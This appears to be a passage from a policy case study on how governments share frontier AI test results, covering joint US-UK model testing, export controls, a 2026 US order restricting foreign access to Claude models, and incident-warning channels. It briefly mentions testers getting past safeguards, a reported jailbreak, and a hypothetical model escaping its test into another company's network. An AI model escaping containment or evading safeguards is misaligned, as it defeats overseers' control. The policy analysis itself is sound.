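The British and American institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 and tested two unreleased models together that autumn. They gave Anthropic their findings on the first, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release on 22 October, and published their report four weeks later, on 19 November. OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December, and the institutes' report followed on 18 December.

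The institutes ran separate tests on the same subjects: biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For Sonnet, they also tested the safeguards and got past the built-in ones in most cases. Because the tests were separate, the institutes could share their conclusions without giving each other their questions.

It also showed how much results can depend on the choice of test. The Americans tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 45%, against 35% for the best older model. The British used 47 challenges, 32 of which they had kept private. Of the challenges at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best older model solved 46%. A government that saw only the American result would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one that saw only the British result. The American tests also found three cryptography problems that o1 could solve and no older model could, an early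 sign of an ability that mattered a great deal two years later.

The two institutes still work together. In 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3. Because the model is Chinese, the assessment raised fewer questions about an American developer's secrets. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the American centre, under its newest name, as a partner in testing and research.

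### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The members mostly work on methods for testing AI models.

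The members have published three joint exercises, all on models whose weights anyone can download. This avoided the need for developers' consent, because no member had to share a developer's secrets with another.

- In the first, in 2024, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Small differences in how they set up the same test changed the scores.
- The second, in 2025, covered ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the models that the testers used as automatic graders made enough mistakes that people had to check them.
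- The third, also in 2025, tested AI agents. Results depended on settings such as how many attempts the agent got, and testers had to read the transcripts to see why it had failed.

If the agency shares only pages 1 and 2 of the Heron report, a foreign institute learns that Heron succeeded six times in ten but can't compare that with its own results. It also needs the settings: how long each run lasted, which tools Heron had and what counted as success. Most of these are harmless to share, but they are on pages 8 to 11 with the network map, which the contractor wants to protect. The agency would do well to put them on a separate page.

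Countries also make arrangements in pairs. Britain and Canada renewed theirs on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on what the most advanced models can do and how to test them, and says the two countries will explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. Sensitive reports will go through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", those of the intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. These channels save the institutes from building their own secure system, but researchers without a clearance can't read the reports.

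### Export controls

Even if everyone involved consents, American export law may forbid the transfer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. "Technology" here means information for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Heron's score hardly fits that definition, but the account of its training on pages 5 to 7 might. Lawfully published information is generally exempt.

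If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a British colleague there, US law treats this as an export to Britain, known as a "deemed export". The ordinary deemed export rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or refugees. Whether the engineer needs a licence depends on the technology and the colleague's country, and sharing with a British colleague often doesn't require one.

It is less clear how these rules apply to a model. The Biden administration tried in January 2025 to control the export of some models' weights, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Just Security points out that a foreign user may be able to get controlled information from a model with an ordinary login, without having the weights. A tester who asks a model for controlled technical details and gets a correct answer may need a licence to show the transcript to a foreign colleague.

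### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier, and Claude Mythos 5. The directive applied to all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The part of the letter quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* has no exception for permanent residents or allied governments. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to advanced AI models.

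Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why Americans lost access too: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. (It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect this information.)

The government shared very little of its evidence, even with the developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials described a possible jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic was trying to restore access to its product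 when it gave this account, but the government hasn't published a different one.

UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, alongside the US government and several private organisations. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. This experience made UK AISI one of the few bodies that could have judged whether the new technique was serious, but the order, as Anthropic described it, barred its foreign staff from the model. They therefore couldn't run the test that would have settled the question, though they could still read their old results.

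The order also shut out the European Union, days after Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June following weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The think tank argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone would need in a shared crisis. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June over the loss of access.

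On 26 June the US government let a limited group of vetted American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government on foreign access to Mythos.

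The order lasted 18 days but could affect testing for longer. A foreign institute now has to plan for losing access to a model during an evaluation, and an evaluator with foreign staff has to know who could continue the work without them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

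### Whether Britain has to wait for the American review

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and said only a set of American organisations could use it.

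A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The policy must have been fairly recent, because UK AISI had tested Fable's safeguards before its release in June, during the same weeks as the US government.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. The two companies and Trump's representatives did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), so the claim of a reversal rests on one newspaper's report. UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with that report, since OpenAI supplied a version without safeguards, but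 they don't prove that the institute had the model before release.

Executive Order 14409 doesn't forbid a developer from showing its model to a foreign government at the same time as the United States, although RUSI reads the order's 30-day review as giving the United States access before every other country. The unpublished framework for reviewing covered frontier models may or may not contain a rule about this, and Conner still considered the question open two days after The Telegraph's report.

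The framework probably can't stop a developer from sharing with UK AISI, but a developer would probably hesitate to ignore a request from officials who had cut off Anthropic's foreign users with 90 minutes' notice. If so, publishing the framework would not fully settle whether developers feel free to share, and the September request might not appear in it.

Even a rule that only makes Britain wait would reduce the time for testing and repairs. With six weeks until Heron's release, UK AISI could test it for the whole period alongside the Americans. Waiting for a full American review would leave UK AISI the same 12 days as the trusted partners, and the developer would have even less time to fix any problems UK AISI found. UK AISI has little to bargain with. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) observes that it depends on companies' goodwill. After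 September, it evidently also depends on Washington's goodwill.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In late 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was a harder problem than the flaw in the file-transfer program. One company can repair a program, but a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method affects everyone who uses it, and they have to switch to a different method. All of these users need a warning, but very few people need the details.

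| Who found out | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | "Recent months" | The findings themselves, each company separately |
| The US government | "Promptly" afterwards | The weaknesses, in unknown detail |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | By 3 December | Enough to judge the discovery new and valid |
| The public | 2 December | AI companies had found something affecting some cryptography in use |
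| The public | 3 December | The discovery was separate from Anthropic's published research |
| The public | 5 December | Which companies had found the weaknesses, and that they lie in the mathematics |

The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued the first public warning. They described no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. It also told them to remove several encryption methods that the government hasn't approved. As *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out, the NSA didn't say that anyone had broken those methods, so readers can't treat its guidance as a list of what the models had found.

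The NSA issued its warning two days after Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new post-quantum standards. One of the papers described a theoretical attack. False claims that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method, were already circulating, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). So many readers couldn't tell whether the NSA meant the lattice papers or something else.

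Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, clarified to journalists on 3 December that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Whitehouse had learned of the discovery from the NCSC's American partner through classified channels. The prime minister's office also backed the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

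Whitehouse's answers show roughly what the originator rule allows an official to disclose. He could say that the discovery was real, that there was no immediate threat and that he didn't expect criminals to exploit it. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". Two days later the companies named themselves. A British official probably couldn't have named them without asking Washington.

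The British confirmation is useful evidence because the NCSC employs people who can judge such a result, and the agency would look foolish if the discovery turned out to be wrong. But it isn't a full second opinion, because the NCSC hasn't said whether its staff reproduced the work or read an American summary of it. Anthropic had handled the lattice papers differently. It showed them to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government, then published them for anyone to check. It could publish them safely because those results don't threaten any system in use today.

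Anthropic's (2026) joint statement with OpenAI adds that the companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. The dates would show how long the government knew before it warned anyone, and could help a rival work out which generation of models can do this.

No public information shows whether the US government told any government besides Britain's. If it didn't, Britain couldn't pass the details to France or Japan without US permission. Those countries can still follow the public advice to change methods, which is why a tearline works better here than it would for most findings. But replacing cryptography takes years, and a government that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which systems to replace first.

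Outsiders can learn a little from what the informed parties do, but the signals conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC has called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which the most important British systems should move by the end of 2030.

### The US–China channel and the Paris Call

Countries that don't trust each other with secrets may still need to warn each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A warning can be very short. If Heron escaped from its test and got into a Chinese company's network, China would need to know which machines it had reached and how to shut it out, but not how the developer had trained it.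 The US government should now have more to report, since Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, also promises shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), and neither the United States nor China signed it, though OpenAI and Anthropic did. Either company can directly alert the other signatories to an incident it discovers itself, without needing a government's consent as originator of the information. It would still need an American agency's permission to send an alert that relied on information the agency had given it in confidence.
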